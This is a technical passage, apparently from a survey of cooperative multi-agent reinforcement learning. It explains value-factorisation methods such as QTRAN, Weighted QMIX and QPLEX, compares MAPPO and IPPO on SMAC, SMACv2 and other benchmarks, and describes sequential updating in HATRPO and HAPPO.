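A policy gradient update evaluates an agent's action by its average result over what the teammates currently do. This averaging led the learners in the Climb Game to a shadowed equilibrium, and in this table it leads them away from A. A method that stores a value for each joint action does not need the average, because it can record that the reward is 8 when both agents choose A. Each agent then chooses A, assuming its teammate will do the same.

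Such a method still averages each joint value over randomness in the environment, so a lucky reward will not mislead it for long, though it might mislead an optimistic individual learner.

The escape works only if the agents try the best joint action often enough and the value function can rank it first. VDN's value function often can't. When the data cover all joint actions evenly, the best additive fit ranks each agent's actions by their average value over the teammates' actions, as a decentralised critic does. VDN maximises over the fitted values, but the averaging has already removed the information the agents need.

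### QTRAN, Weighted QMIX and QPLEX

QTRAN keeps a sum for choosing actions but no longer requires it to equal the team value. A separate network learns an unrestricted joint value $Q$, and another learns a correction $V$ that does not depend on the actions. The sum has to satisfy

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)+V(\mathbf{h})-Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{for the agents' greedy joint action,}\\ \ge 0 & \text{for every other joint action.}\end{cases}$$

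The conditions allow the sum to overestimate the value of any joint action that the agents reject. In the table above, suppose each agent gives A a value of 4 and the other actions 0, with $V=0$. The sum is then 8 when both agents choose A, which matches the true value. It is 4 when only one chooses A, where the true value is −12, and 0 when neither does, where the true value is 0. The conditions therefore hold, and the agents choose A. If the agents preferred B, no values could satisfy the conditions, because the sum for A with A would have to exceed the sum for the greedy choice, which is the largest sum by definition.

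Solving these conditions exactly would mean checking every joint action, so QTRAN instead adds a penalty whenever a sampled action violates them. In large tasks, these penalties are hard to optimise. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that QTRAN did badly in one SMAC battle and took far longer than VDN or QMIX to learn an easier one. It is also less certain than many later papers assume that QTRAN can represent every function that satisfies individual-global-max. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that the proofs show only that QTRAN's solutions satisfy individual-global-max.

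Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixture but gives some joint actions more weight in the squared error. In the idealised version, the best joint action has a weight of 1 and all others have a small weight $\alpha$. An alternative gives full weight to every joint action whose value the mixture currently underestimates. In the version of the table with a best payoff of 6, setting $\alpha=0.1$ reduces the error of ranking A first to 28.8, while ranking it last gives an error of at least 92.8. The method also trains an unrestricted joint value network. The monotonic mixture selects the best next action and the unrestricted network estimates its value, so the mixture's errors do not enter the targets.

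Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues state that for some $\alpha$ the weighted fit always has the correct best action, and conclude that the idealised algorithm converges to an optimal policy. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a payoff table for which no $\alpha$ works. This can happen in a two-by-two table where agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column. Suppose the payoffs are 4 and 0 in the top row, and 3 and 3 in the bottom row. Ranking the top row first requires the mixture to give the 0 and the 3 in the right-hand column a common value of 1.5, which adds a weighted squared error of $4.5\alpha$. Ranking the bottom row first only requires raising the left-hand 3 to about 4, which adds an error below $\alpha$. The fit therefore ranks the bottom row first for every $\alpha$,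 and the team gets 3 instead of 4.

QPLEX applies the monotonic restriction to advantages. Each agent's advantage is zero for its best action and negative for the others. The mixing network multiplies these advantages by positive weights, which may depend on the whole joint action, and adds the results to the value of the greedy joint action. In the table, if A has an advantage of 0 and the other actions have −1, a weight of 20 lowers the value from 8 to −12 when one agent deviates from A, and weights of 4 each lower it from 8 to 0 when both do. QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies individual-global-max, and it learned this table almost exactly.

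QPLEX's mixing network is much larger than QMIX's. In one SMAC battle, the original version had about 476,000 weights, compared with 41,000 for QMIX. QPLEX can represent the right answer, but training may still not find it. By construction, no joint action can have a higher value than the one the agents currently prefer. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if agents that prefer it still prefer it after the method has refitted its values. They found that QPLEX can have several suboptimal stable points, so the result depends on where the agents start.

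Tao and colleagues propose fitting the values in several rounds. After each round, their method subtracts the payoff of the joint action just chosen and replaces negative results with zero. If the agents first settle on a joint action with payoff 0 in the table above, the subtraction changes nothing, but the clipping turns every −12 into 0. The new table has a single 8 among zeros, which even a monotonic mixture can represent, so the agents choose A in the next round. The drawback is that the values must be fitted repeatedly. Tao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on SMAC and in predator-and-prey tasks that penalise miscoordination.

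### The StarCraft results and the dispute over tuning

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues first tested QMIX in 2018 on six StarCraft II battles, with 20 runs per method. Independent Q-learners never learned to win consistently. Units trained with VDN learned to concentrate their fire and won most battles between identical marines. QMIX did best overall, and its lead was largest in battles with several types of unit. In two of these, VDN did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy. With QMIX, the team's close-range zealots learned to block the enemy's zealots while the long-range stalkers fired from safety. QMIX needed both the state and the nonlinear mixing to do well in battles with several types of unit.

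In 2020, the journal version extended the comparison to all fourteen SMAC scenarios. QMIX had the highest median win rate averaged over them, ahead of VDN, independent Q-learning and COMA. Many researchers then published variants that loosened or removed QMIX's monotonicity restriction, and reported that these beat QMIX.

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that many of these gains came from details of the code. They kept QMIX's mixing restriction but changed its optimiser, used returns over several steps, enlarged the networks and lengthened the exploration phase. QMIX's best median win rate rose from 0% to 100% in one of the hardest scenarios, from 0% to 93% in another and from 3% to 93% in a third.

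They then tuned all the algorithms the same way and compared them on nine hard scenarios and a predator-and-prey task. QMIX averaged 94.9%, against 92.5% for QPLEX, 91.2% for VDN and 90.5% for Weighted QMIX. Much of QMIX's lead over VDN came from one scenario, where QMIX won 75% of battles and VDN won 43%. Without that scenario, VDN was less than one percentage point behind. Five runs per method are hardly enough to establish a ranking, but the results weaken the claim that looser restrictions had brought large gains on SMAC.

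Hu, Harding and colleagues went further and argued that the monotonicity restriction helps. They tested it in two actor-critic methods, whose agents do not need individual-global-max to choose actions. Removing the restriction from the critic slowed learning in both. They argue that this is because SMAC's rewards nearly add up across agents, since one can divide the damage among the units that caused it and the victory bonus among all of them. A monotonic mixture would then exclude many useless functions and few useful ones.

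Under this explanation, the finding also applies only to tasks of that kind. *Weighted QMIX* includes a predator-and-prey task that QMIX could not solve because of its restriction. Hu, Harding and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty from −12 to −0.5 in a game like the payoff table above, but with a best payoff of 12. QMIX then finds the best joint action. Designers can do this when the penalty is only a training signal, but not when it measures real damage that the agents must learn to avoid.

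*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It removed the restriction from QMIX itself and had the agents explore by acting almost greedily. In a game where two agents get 12 for one joint action but 10 whenever either picks a certain other action, this version learned the payoffs correctly and found the joint action worth 12, while ordinary QMIX chose one worth 10. The modified version also learned better policies than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN in three SMAC battles and three football tasks.

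The theory offered for these results does not hold. Hu, Cui and colleagues claim that if the team value fits all payoffs exactly but the agents' individual choices are wrong, training will move away from that solution because it is a saddle point of the loss. But their loss is a sum of squared errors with non-negative weights, so it cannot be negative. An exact fit has zero loss and is therefore a minimum, not a saddle point.

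The benchmark comparison also changed more than the restriction, because the unrestricted version used different training targets and had a reward for exploring unfamiliar states. The individually tuned QMIX of 2021 had already won at least 93% of games on the same three SMAC battles. The matrix games remain good evidence that an unrestricted mixture can find coordinated actions that QMIX misses, but the SMAC results do not show that the restriction held QMIX back.

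### Factored critics

Actor-critic methods can also build their critic from individual values. DOP, a method from 2020, uses a weighted sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\sum_i w_i(\mathbf{h})\,Q_i(\mathbf{h},a_i)+b(\mathbf{h}),\qquad w_i(\mathbf{h})>0.$$

Each actor learns only from its own term, $w_iQ_i\nabla\log\pi_i$, so its update avoids the noise from teammates' actions that a centralised critic passes on. This takes less computation than COMA's baseline, but the critic cannot represent interactions between actions. The factored critics in FACMAC and VDAC-mix use nonlinear mixtures that can, but their actors have to learn from the full team value, so their updates again include noise from teammates' actions.

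*Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (Wang, Deng and Ren, 2025) describes the problem as one agent's mistakes pushing its teammates away from good actions. With an exact critic, part of this effect is noise that cancels out. The rest comes from averaging over teammates, which creates shadowed equilibria, and a linear critic does not remove this second part.

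Their method changes the objective instead. It samples many joint actions from the current policies, evaluates them with a monotonic critic like QMIX's, and keeps only those with the highest values. Training then makes each actor more likely to choose its own part of the kept joint actions. Suppose both agents act at random in the payoff table above and the method keeps the best tenth of the samples. About one sample in nine is A with A, so with a correct critic nearly all the kept samples would be that joint action, and both agents would become more likely to choose A. A separate set of policies keeps the sampling varied while the main policies become greedy. Wang and colleagues report strong results on SMAC's harder battles and in predator-and-prey with continuous movement. However, a monotonic critic may undervalue A with A, as QMIX did, and the selection would then reinforce the wrong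 actions.

### Factored actions and shared information

The same mathematics applies to a single agent that makes several choices at once, such as where to aim and whether to fire. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, treat each choice as if a separate agent made it. Since one agent actually makes them all with the same information, decentralised execution is not needed, and individual-global-max only speeds up the search for the best combination.

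In simple single-agent tasks, QPLEX-style monotonic mixing did no better across 220 configurations than a network and reward signal shared by all the choices that make up an action. Factored critics did help PPO with discrete actions, because they directed credit to the choices that mattered in a given state. Making the choices one after another gave the best results overall but took more computation. A decentralised team generally cannot do this, because each agent would need to know what the previous agents had chosen.

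QMIX remains in use as a component of other methods. *SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) keeps its mixing network but lets the agents' networks exchange information before they compute the individual values. This method matched or beat the best of twelve alternatives in each of five tasks. The paper describes the method's execution as decentralised, but the individual values depend on teammates' current observations, so agents must receive that information whenever they act, whereas an agent trained with plain QMIX needs only its own history.

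## MAPPO and IPPO: the same algorithm with and without a centralised value function

Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) and independent PPO (IPPO) are both versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. They differ only in the value function's input, which is information about the whole team in MAPPO and one agent's own observations in IPPO. Comparing them is therefore closer to a controlled experiment than most comparisons between centralised and independent learners, which change several things at once. For example, the critics that Foerster and colleagues compared in 2017 differed in network architecture as well as in input.

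Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested MAPPO and IPPO on four benchmarks. At the time, most researchers preferred methods such as MADDPG and QMIX, which learn repeatedly from stored experience. PPO discards its data after a few updates, so researchers expected it to need far more. Yu and colleagues found that PPO usually matched or beat these methods with a similar amount of data.

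### Advantage estimates and clipped updates

PPO needs an estimate of each action's advantage. The one-step estimate, $r_t+\gamma V-V$, relies heavily on the value function and is wrong if the value function is wrong. The full return minus $V$ relies on what actually happened, so it is noisy. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) blends the two. If $x_t$ is whatever the value function receives as input at step $t$, the estimate is

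$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how the estimates are weighted. At $\lambda=0$, only the one-step estimate remains. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(x_t)$.

Suppose a battle lasts three steps, with no discounting. The value function predicts 12, 12 and 14 at successive steps, and the rewards are 1, 0 and 11. The one-step errors $\delta$ are 1, 2 and −3. The first action's advantage is 1 with $\lambda=0$ and 0 with $\lambda=1$, because the team's total reward was the predicted 12. With the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, it is $1+0.95\times2-0.95^2\times3\approx0.19$.

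In this formula, $V(x_t)$ is a baseline, so errors in it do not bias the gradient. The later values stand in for rewards that the estimate does not count in full, so errors in them can bias the gradient, as in Dec-Tiger. A global input can reduce noise through the baseline, by accounting for chance events elsewhere on the map, but it can also add bias through the later values. The proof that centralised critics add variance applies to critics whose output multiplies the gradient directly, so it does not show whether MAPPO or IPPO has the noisier gradient.

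PPO then updates the policy several times on the same data. The further the policy moves from the one that collected the data, the less reliable the advantages become. PPO tracks this with the ratio between an action's new and old probability:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i|h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i|h_i)},\qquad L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

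The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.5 under the old policy and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability above 0.6 does not increase the objective any further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering it below 0.4. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the probability of an action with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.3, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the range, but the ratio can still leave it because updates for other situations change the same network weights.

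### One round of training

Each round of MAPPO training begins by running a batch of episodes. At each step, every agent's actor receives that agent's observation, updates its hidden state and samples an action. The value function receives the global information, updates its own hidden state and predicts the return. After the episodes, the algorithm computes the advantages with GAE and sums the discounted rewards that followed each step to get the value function's targets.

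The algorithm then splits the episodes into chunks and trains on them several times. Each pass updates the actor to increase the clipped objective plus a small bonus for randomness in its choice of actions. It also updates the value function to reduce its squared error, with a similar clip that limits the benefit of large changes in its predictions. The algorithm then discards the data and collects a new batch.

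IPPO follows the same steps as MAPPO, but its value function takes the agent's own observation instead of global information. In nearly all the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the agents shared one actor and one value function, so even IPPO's training was partly centralised.

### What the global input added in 2021

On SMAC, Yu and colleagues ran each method six times on each of 23 maps. MAPPO and IPPO had the same median win rate on fourteen maps and were within four percentage points of each other on eight more. Each evaluation had 32 battles, so one battle was worth about three points. The only clear difference was in the largest marine battle, 27 against 30, where MAPPO won 93.8% and IPPO 69.5%.

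| Median win rate (%) | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX | MAPPO without shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 | 44.4 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 78.4 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 | not tested |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 37.8 |
| Mixed infantry with air support (MMM2) | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 13.0 |
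| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings (corridor) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 82.2 |

Sharing network weights between agents made a much bigger difference than the value function's input. Without sharing, each network learned from only one agent's experience, and MAPPO's win rate fell by 18 to 78 percentage points in these battles. QMIX was far behind in two of them, but its settings may explain part of that gap. Hu, Harding and colleagues greatly improved QMIX's results on SMAC's hardest maps by using better settings.

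The near-ties between MAPPO and IPPO fit the Climb Game analysis, in which exact local and centralised critics give the same gradient on average.

In Hanabi, the global input mattered more as the team grew. Yu and colleagues added each player's own hidden cards to the input of MAPPO's value function. The maximum score is 25:

| Players | MAPPO, average | IPPO, average | MAPPO, best run | IPPO, best run |
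|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 24.23 | 24.19 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 24.01 | 23.87 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.71 | 23.06 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 23.16 | 22.54 |

IPPO matches MAPPO with two players but averages 2.29 points less with five. The averages cover as few as three runs, and the best five-player runs differ by only 0.62 points. Much of the difference in the averages therefore comes from poor IPPO runs, which suggests that the global input made training more reliable.

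Yu and colleagues conclude that a centralised critic can be crucial, but they did not test why its benefit grows with team size. The amount of hidden information does not explain this growth, because a Hanabi player is missing only their own hand, which has five cards in two- or three-player games and four in larger ones.

The other two benchmarks add little to the comparison between MAPPO and IPPO. In the particle world, IPPO finished slightly below MAPPO in the speaker-and-listener task and in a similar task where both agents speak and move. In Google Research Football, each agent's observation already contains the full state, so MAPPO and IPPO are the same method, and the results only show how PPO compares with other algorithms. For example, PPO scored in 88% of three-against-one attacks and QMIX in 8%.

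### Four inputs for the value function

"Global information" can mean several things. Yu and colleagues compared four designs on SMAC:

| Input | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joined observations | All agents' observations, one after another | Poor, especially with many agents |
| Environment state | The simulator's own description of all units | Better, but weak on the harder maps |
| Agent-specific state | The environment state plus one agent's observation | Strong |
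| Pruned agent-specific state | The same, without features that appear twice | Strong, and better than the unpruned version on several maps |

The joined observations are the largest input and performed worst. In the battle of 27 marines against 30, up to 27 observations may describe the same enemy, each from a different position. The network has to learn that these descriptions refer to one unit, without any extra battles to learn from. This input also leaves out any unit that no agent can see.

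The environment state is compact, but it omits features from each agent's observation, such as the agent's identity, its available actions and its distance from other units. The agent-specific state supplies the distances directly, so the network doesn't have to learn to compute them from the units' positions. It also brings the value function closer to the history-and-state critic that Lyu and colleagues recommend, because a recurrent network that receives the state and the agent's observation at every step can retain information from the agent's past observations.

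Pruning had its largest apparent effect in the battle of three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots. MAPPO's win rate was 84.4% with the pruned input and 63.3% with the unpruned one, while IPPO's was 82.8%. The standard deviations across runs were between 19 and 34 percentage points, so these figures do not establish a ranking. Still, the two versions of MAPPO differed from each other by more than either differed from IPPO.

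Dead units cause a further problem. When a marine dies, its own observation becomes zeros apart from its identity, but the global part of the value function's input does not. The value function has few examples of this mixture to learn from, because an agent is dead in only about 20% of steps. Yu and colleagues got the best results by replacing the whole input with zeros and the agent's identity, so that the value function only has to learn one average value for each dead agent.

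The two simpler designs are still in use. *GARDEN* (2026), which tests automatically designed rewards, trains agents with MAPPO. The value function receives joined observations in the two-player cooking game Overcooked and the global state in battles modelled on SMACv2. With only two players, the joined input remains manageable.

### Settings that keep updates small and accurate

Yu and colleagues also varied PPO's settings and found that those common in single-agent learning often worked poorly. In single-agent continuous control, researchers usually split the data into 32 or 64 mini-batches and train on it tens of times. On SMAC, using all the data as one batch gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps, while splitting it into four mini-batches made MAPPO fail on all the maps selected for that comparison. Five or ten passes through the data worked well, but fifteen led to worse policies on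 hard maps.

Tight clipping also helped. With $\epsilon=0.05$, MAPPO learned more slowly on several maps but reached consistently high win rates. Values of 0.2 and above often gave worse final results, although 0.2 is common in single-agent training. Final performance was also poor when the batch was below a certain size, while batches well above that size used more data for little or no gain.

Value normalisation standardises the value function's targets using their running mean and standard deviation, then converts the predictions back to the original scale for computing GAE. Normalisation never harmed training and was essential in cooperative navigation, where returns range from below −200 to 0.

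Yu and colleagues link the small number of passes and the tight clipping to non-stationarity. Both limit how much the agents' policies change between batches, and therefore how much each agent's teammates change. They say that normalisation keeps the value targets on a stable scale, and that large batches with little splitting give more accurate gradients.

The link to non-stationarity is their hypothesis, which they did not test directly. It is plausible because PPO clips each agent's ratio separately. If every agent makes its chosen action 1.2 times as probable, the joint action becomes about 2.5 times as probable with five agents and about 137 times as probable with 27. At a ratio of 1.05, the factors are only 1.3 and 3.7. HATRPO and HAPPO later addressed this problem by updating agents in turn.

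Another possible explanation is that repeated passes over one batch fit the policy to chance features of that batch, which can happen even with a single agent. Holding the teammates fixed while one agent learns could separate this effect from that of changing teammates. Yu and colleagues varied the settings only for MAPPO, so their results do not show whether a centralised value function makes a team more or less sensitive to those settings.

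### From SMAC to SMACv2

To make the comparison fair, Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX and MADDPG over as many hyperparameter combinations as PPO, and checked that both performed at least as well as in their original publications. For some other algorithms, including both of those they compared with PPO in Hanabi, they relied on published scores. All their tasks had discrete actions, and nearly all had interchangeable agents, which favours sharing weights.

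SMAC itself is a more serious limitation. Ellis and colleagues trained blind policies, which received only the time step and the agent's identity, and these still won many battles on the map that pits 27 marines against 30. MAPPO clearly beat IPPO only on this map, and even its advantage there may have little to do with coping with partial information.

Ellis and colleagues also tested how much the team value depends on the state. For trained QMIX teams, they hid every feature of the state and observations and trained a network to predict the team value from the time step alone. The typical error was below 12% of the average value in every scenario they tested except five marines against six. If the time step alone predicts the value this well, adding the global state can improve the prediction only a little. IPPO's success on SMAC is therefore weak evidence that local value functions are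 sufficient in general.

SMACv2, published in 2023, was designed to address these problems. It has fifteen scenarios, five for each of StarCraft's three races, with teams of five, ten or twenty agents. Before each battle, the environment draws each unit from three types. It then either places the armies on opposite sides of the map or surrounds the agents with enemies. Units also have the same sight and attack ranges as in the game, except that SMACv2 sets a minimum attack range. Blind policies failed to learn a good strategy in any scenario.

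MAPPO and IPPO still performed almost identically, and Ellis and colleagues concluded that MAPPO gained little from the global state. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO. It learned faster and finished well ahead in two scenarios, but their final results were otherwise similar. However, each method had only three runs, and MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training stopped after 10 million steps. QMIX also needs more memory because it stores old episodes.

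A harder version of SMACv2 is better suited to testing a centralised value function. It hides each enemy from every agent except the first to see it, so agents hold information that their teammates need but cannot observe. Ellis and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the performance of both QMIX and MAPPO, though QMIX's fell less. They did not report IPPO's results for this version, so the effect of giving the value function global input is unknown there.

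In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined what agents need in order to do well on a wider set of benchmarks. They trained IPPO and MAPPO teams on 37 scenarios with ten runs each, tuned the settings for every scenario and gave each agent its own networks. Agents with memory did significantly better than agents without it in only 16 scenarios (43%). These included all nine original SMAC maps in the sample and all three SMACv2-style maps, but none of the 16 Overcooked layouts.

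Tessera and colleagues also estimated how much information one agent's history adds about a teammate's next action, beyond what is in the teammate's own history. They detected such information in two thirds of the maps in both SMAC and SMACv2, and suggest that the redesign may not have made private information more important, as it was meant to.

This conclusion doesn't follow. Under decentralised execution, an agent's action depends only on its own history and on randomness independent of its teammates. Given the agent's own history, a teammate's history adds no information about the action, so the true quantity is zero for every team. The positive values must therefore be estimation errors, and they cannot show whether private information matters more in one version than in the other.

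### Comparisons since 2025

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* compares MAPPO and QMIX on tasks without an enemy team, but does not include IPPO. MAPPO was among the most consistent of the eleven methods, while QMIX often fell behind as teams grew. In a foraging task with seven agents on a large grid, MAPPO scored 0.57 and QMIX 0.06. In a game where six agents must hold doors open for each other by standing on pressure plates, MAPPO scored −494 and QMIX −3,462.

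QMIX did better than MAPPO, however, in a cooperative version of the video game Pong, where agents learn from images. QMIX scored about 200 and MAPPO 13. MAPPO also scored lower on the large foraging task than MAA2C, which doesn't use PPO's clipping and scored 0.71. Each result is the average of five runs with default or previously published settings. MAPPO trained much faster than QMIX in most environments. It took about 2 hours on a foraging task, where QMIX took 8, and about 12 hours on a warehouse task, where QMIX took 46.

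*CAMAR* (2025) tests agents on finding routes through a continuous space. MAPPO did best among the ordinary learning methods, followed by IPPO. The versions of DDPG and soft actor-critic with centralised critics did worse than the independent versions. Possible reasons, according to *CAMAR*, are that a single critic has to evaluate the combined states and actions of all agents and that its input grows with the team. MAPPO's value function has an easier task because it does not take the agents' actions as input. The benefit of centralisation in PPO therefore need not carry over to algorithms with a different kind of critic.

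Sparse rewards remain difficult for larger teams even with a global value function. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) compares PPO on SMACv2 with a method that trains agents to reach a goal state. MAPPO's final policy was better on average in five-agent battles, but the goal-reaching method won more often with ten agents.

Two teams can earn the same return while coordinating differently, so in *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) measured coordination as well as return. In their own test environment, agents choose among tasks scattered over a map. If several choose the same task, the nearest agent keeps it and the others lose a turn. With five agents and 100 tasks, MAPPO's return was 5,974 and QMIX's was 5,934, a difference of less than 1%. But QMIX's agents chose the same task as each other more than twice as often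 as MAPPO's.

Every agent in this environment sees the full state. In seven of the nine settings, MAPPO and IPPO had exactly the same average return and rate of clashes, as one would expect if the two programs performed the same calculation. These settings therefore cannot be used to measure the value of global information.

The foraging results are more informative because some of the agents had limited sight. To collect certain items, agents had to stand next to them and load them together. With two agents and limited sight, MAPPO and IPPO both had a return of 0.981, and about half of their attempts to load an item failed. Independent Q-learning had a similar return, 0.990, but only 24% of its attempts failed. Here the process measures differed between PPO and Q-learning, but were almost the same for centralised and local value functions.

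With three agents and limited sight, MAPPO achieved a return of 0.872, compared with 0.785 for IPPO and 0.239 for QMIX. MAPPO's agents also shared the work more evenly than IPPO's and cooperated with a wider range of partners. When the agents could see everything, MAPPO's return was 0.984 and IPPO's was 0.992. This suggests that the global input helped by supplying what the agents could not see, although the 95% confidence intervals for MAPPO and IPPO under limited sight overlap.

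In the warehouse tasks, by contrast, IPPO did better than MAPPO with four robots, even though these robots also have limited sight. IPPO averaged 18.5 deliveries per episode in the smaller warehouse, compared with 4.7 for MAPPO, and 2.7 in the larger one, compared with 0.12 for MAPPO. MAPPO's robots rarely blocked each other in the larger warehouse, where 0.16% of their forward moves failed, compared with 2.3% for IPPO's. That low rate isn't enough to show good coordination, because MAPPO's robots delivered almost nothing.

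Cardei and colleagues used default PPO settings, and returns varied widely between their five runs. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that MAPPO was the best choice for the warehouse in the earlier benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, who tuned every algorithm for each environment. MAPPO's poor delivery results may therefore be due to its settings rather than the global input.

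## HATRPO and HAPPO: updating agents in turn

Small PPO updates limit how much each agent's teammates change between batches. Many descriptions of CTDE instead credit the centralised critic with handling this change. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) write in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a centralised value function "accounts for the non-stationarity caused by others". Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *From Solo to Symphony* that centralised critics make training more stable.

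The argument goes back to MADDPG, which gives each agent a deterministic policy $\mu_i$ and a centralised critic $Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})$. The slope of the critic tells the actor how to change its action:

$$\nabla_{\psi_i}J\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\psi_i}\mu_i(h_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(s,\mathbf{a})\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(h_i)}\right].$$

MADDPG learns from stored experience, much of it from old policies. As Lowe and colleagues argued in 2017, this experience stays valid because the transition probabilities do not depend on the policies once all the agents' actions are known.

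However, the critic has to predict the whole return, and its training target for a stored step is

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q_i\big(s',\mu_1(h'_1),\dots,\mu_n(h'_n)\big).$$

The reward and the next state are stored, but the next actions come from recent policies, so the target changes whenever any agent's policy does. Knowing all the actions therefore removes uncertainty about what teammates did at this step, but not about what they will do later.

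### Two improvements that add up to a loss

A game with only one step has no later actions, so an exact centralised critic never needs to change. Even there, agents can harm the team by updating at the same time:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 2 | 3 |
| Agent 1: B | 3 | 0 |

Suppose both agents always choose A, for a payoff of 2. If either agent switches to B alone, the payoff rises to 3, a gain of 1. If both switch, the payoff falls to 0, a loss of 2. The critic's values are correct for every pair of actions, but each agent uses them to evaluate its own switch as if its teammate will keep choosing A.

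Zhong and colleagues prove a similar result for a game in which the team's reward is 0 if both agents choose the first action, 2 if they choose different actions and −1 if both choose the second. If each agent chooses the first action more than 60% of the time and both then switch to their best reply, the team gets −1, the lowest reward in the game.

Limiting the size of each agent's update does not always prevent this. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each pick a number and the reward is the product. Each agent draws its number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and learns only where to centre it. The centres start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.0625. The trust region limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability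 distributions differ, to 0.5 between the old and new policies. This lets each centre move by at most 1.

Agent 1 moves up to 0.75 because agent 2's centre was positive, and agent 2 moves down to −0.75 because agent 1's was negative. The average reward drops to −0.5625. If agent 2 instead waits for agent 1's update, it moves up to 1.25, and the average reward rises to 0.9375.

In this example, simultaneous updates lower the reward only if the steps are large, with a KL limit above 0.125. Kuba and colleagues set limits of 0.06 in their SMAC experiments and at most 0.001 in their robot experiments, so the example exaggerates the danger for a team of two, though smaller steps can lower the reward in larger teams.

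### Splitting the joint advantage

The agents can avoid the clash if the second one evaluates its options given the first one's new choice. Write $Q^{1:m}(s,a_1,\dots,a_m)$ for the expected return if the first $m$ agents take the given actions and the others follow their present policies. With no actions given, this is $V(s)$, and with all of them given, it is $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$. Agent $m$'s advantage, given what the agents before it chose, is

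$$A_m(s,a_{1:m-1},a_m)=Q^{1:m}(s,a_{1:m})-Q^{1:m-1}(s,a_{1:m-1}).$$

Adding these up for all $n$ agents cancels every intermediate term and leaves

$$\sum_{m=1}^{n}A_m(s,a_{1:m-1},a_m)=Q(s,\mathbf{a})-V(s)=A(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

In the payoff table, with both agents at A, the joint advantage of (B,B) is $0-2=-2$. Agent 1's switch to B contributes $3-2=1$, and agent 2's switch, given that agent 1 now plays B, contributes $0-3=-3$. Agent 2 therefore stays with A, and the team gets 3.

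Kuba and colleagues call this result the multi-agent advantage decomposition. It holds for any team value, whereas QMIX assumes that the team value rises with every individual value. It also holds for any order of the agents, but the order determines which part each agent gets. If agent 2 went first, it would get the 1 and agent 1 the −3, so the parts are a poor measure of how much each agent contributed. COMA's counterfactual advantage would be −3 for both agents, since it compares each agent's B with A while the other plays B. That treats the agents equally, but the two values add up to −6 instead of the actual −2.

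### One round of training

Kuba and colleagues turned the decomposition into two algorithms. HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) extends TRPO, a single-agent method that explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy. HAPPO extends PPO in the same way. "Heterogeneous" means that every agent has its own policy network.

A round begins as in MAPPO, with a batch of experience and a GAE estimate $\hat A$ of the joint advantage. The algorithm then draws a random order and updates the agents one at a time. The first agent uses $M_1=\hat A$ as its advantage. After each agent's update, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action that the agent took:

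$$M_{m+1}=\frac{\pi_m^{\text{new}}(a_m|h_m)}{\pi_m^{\text{old}}(a_m|h_m)}\,M_m.$$

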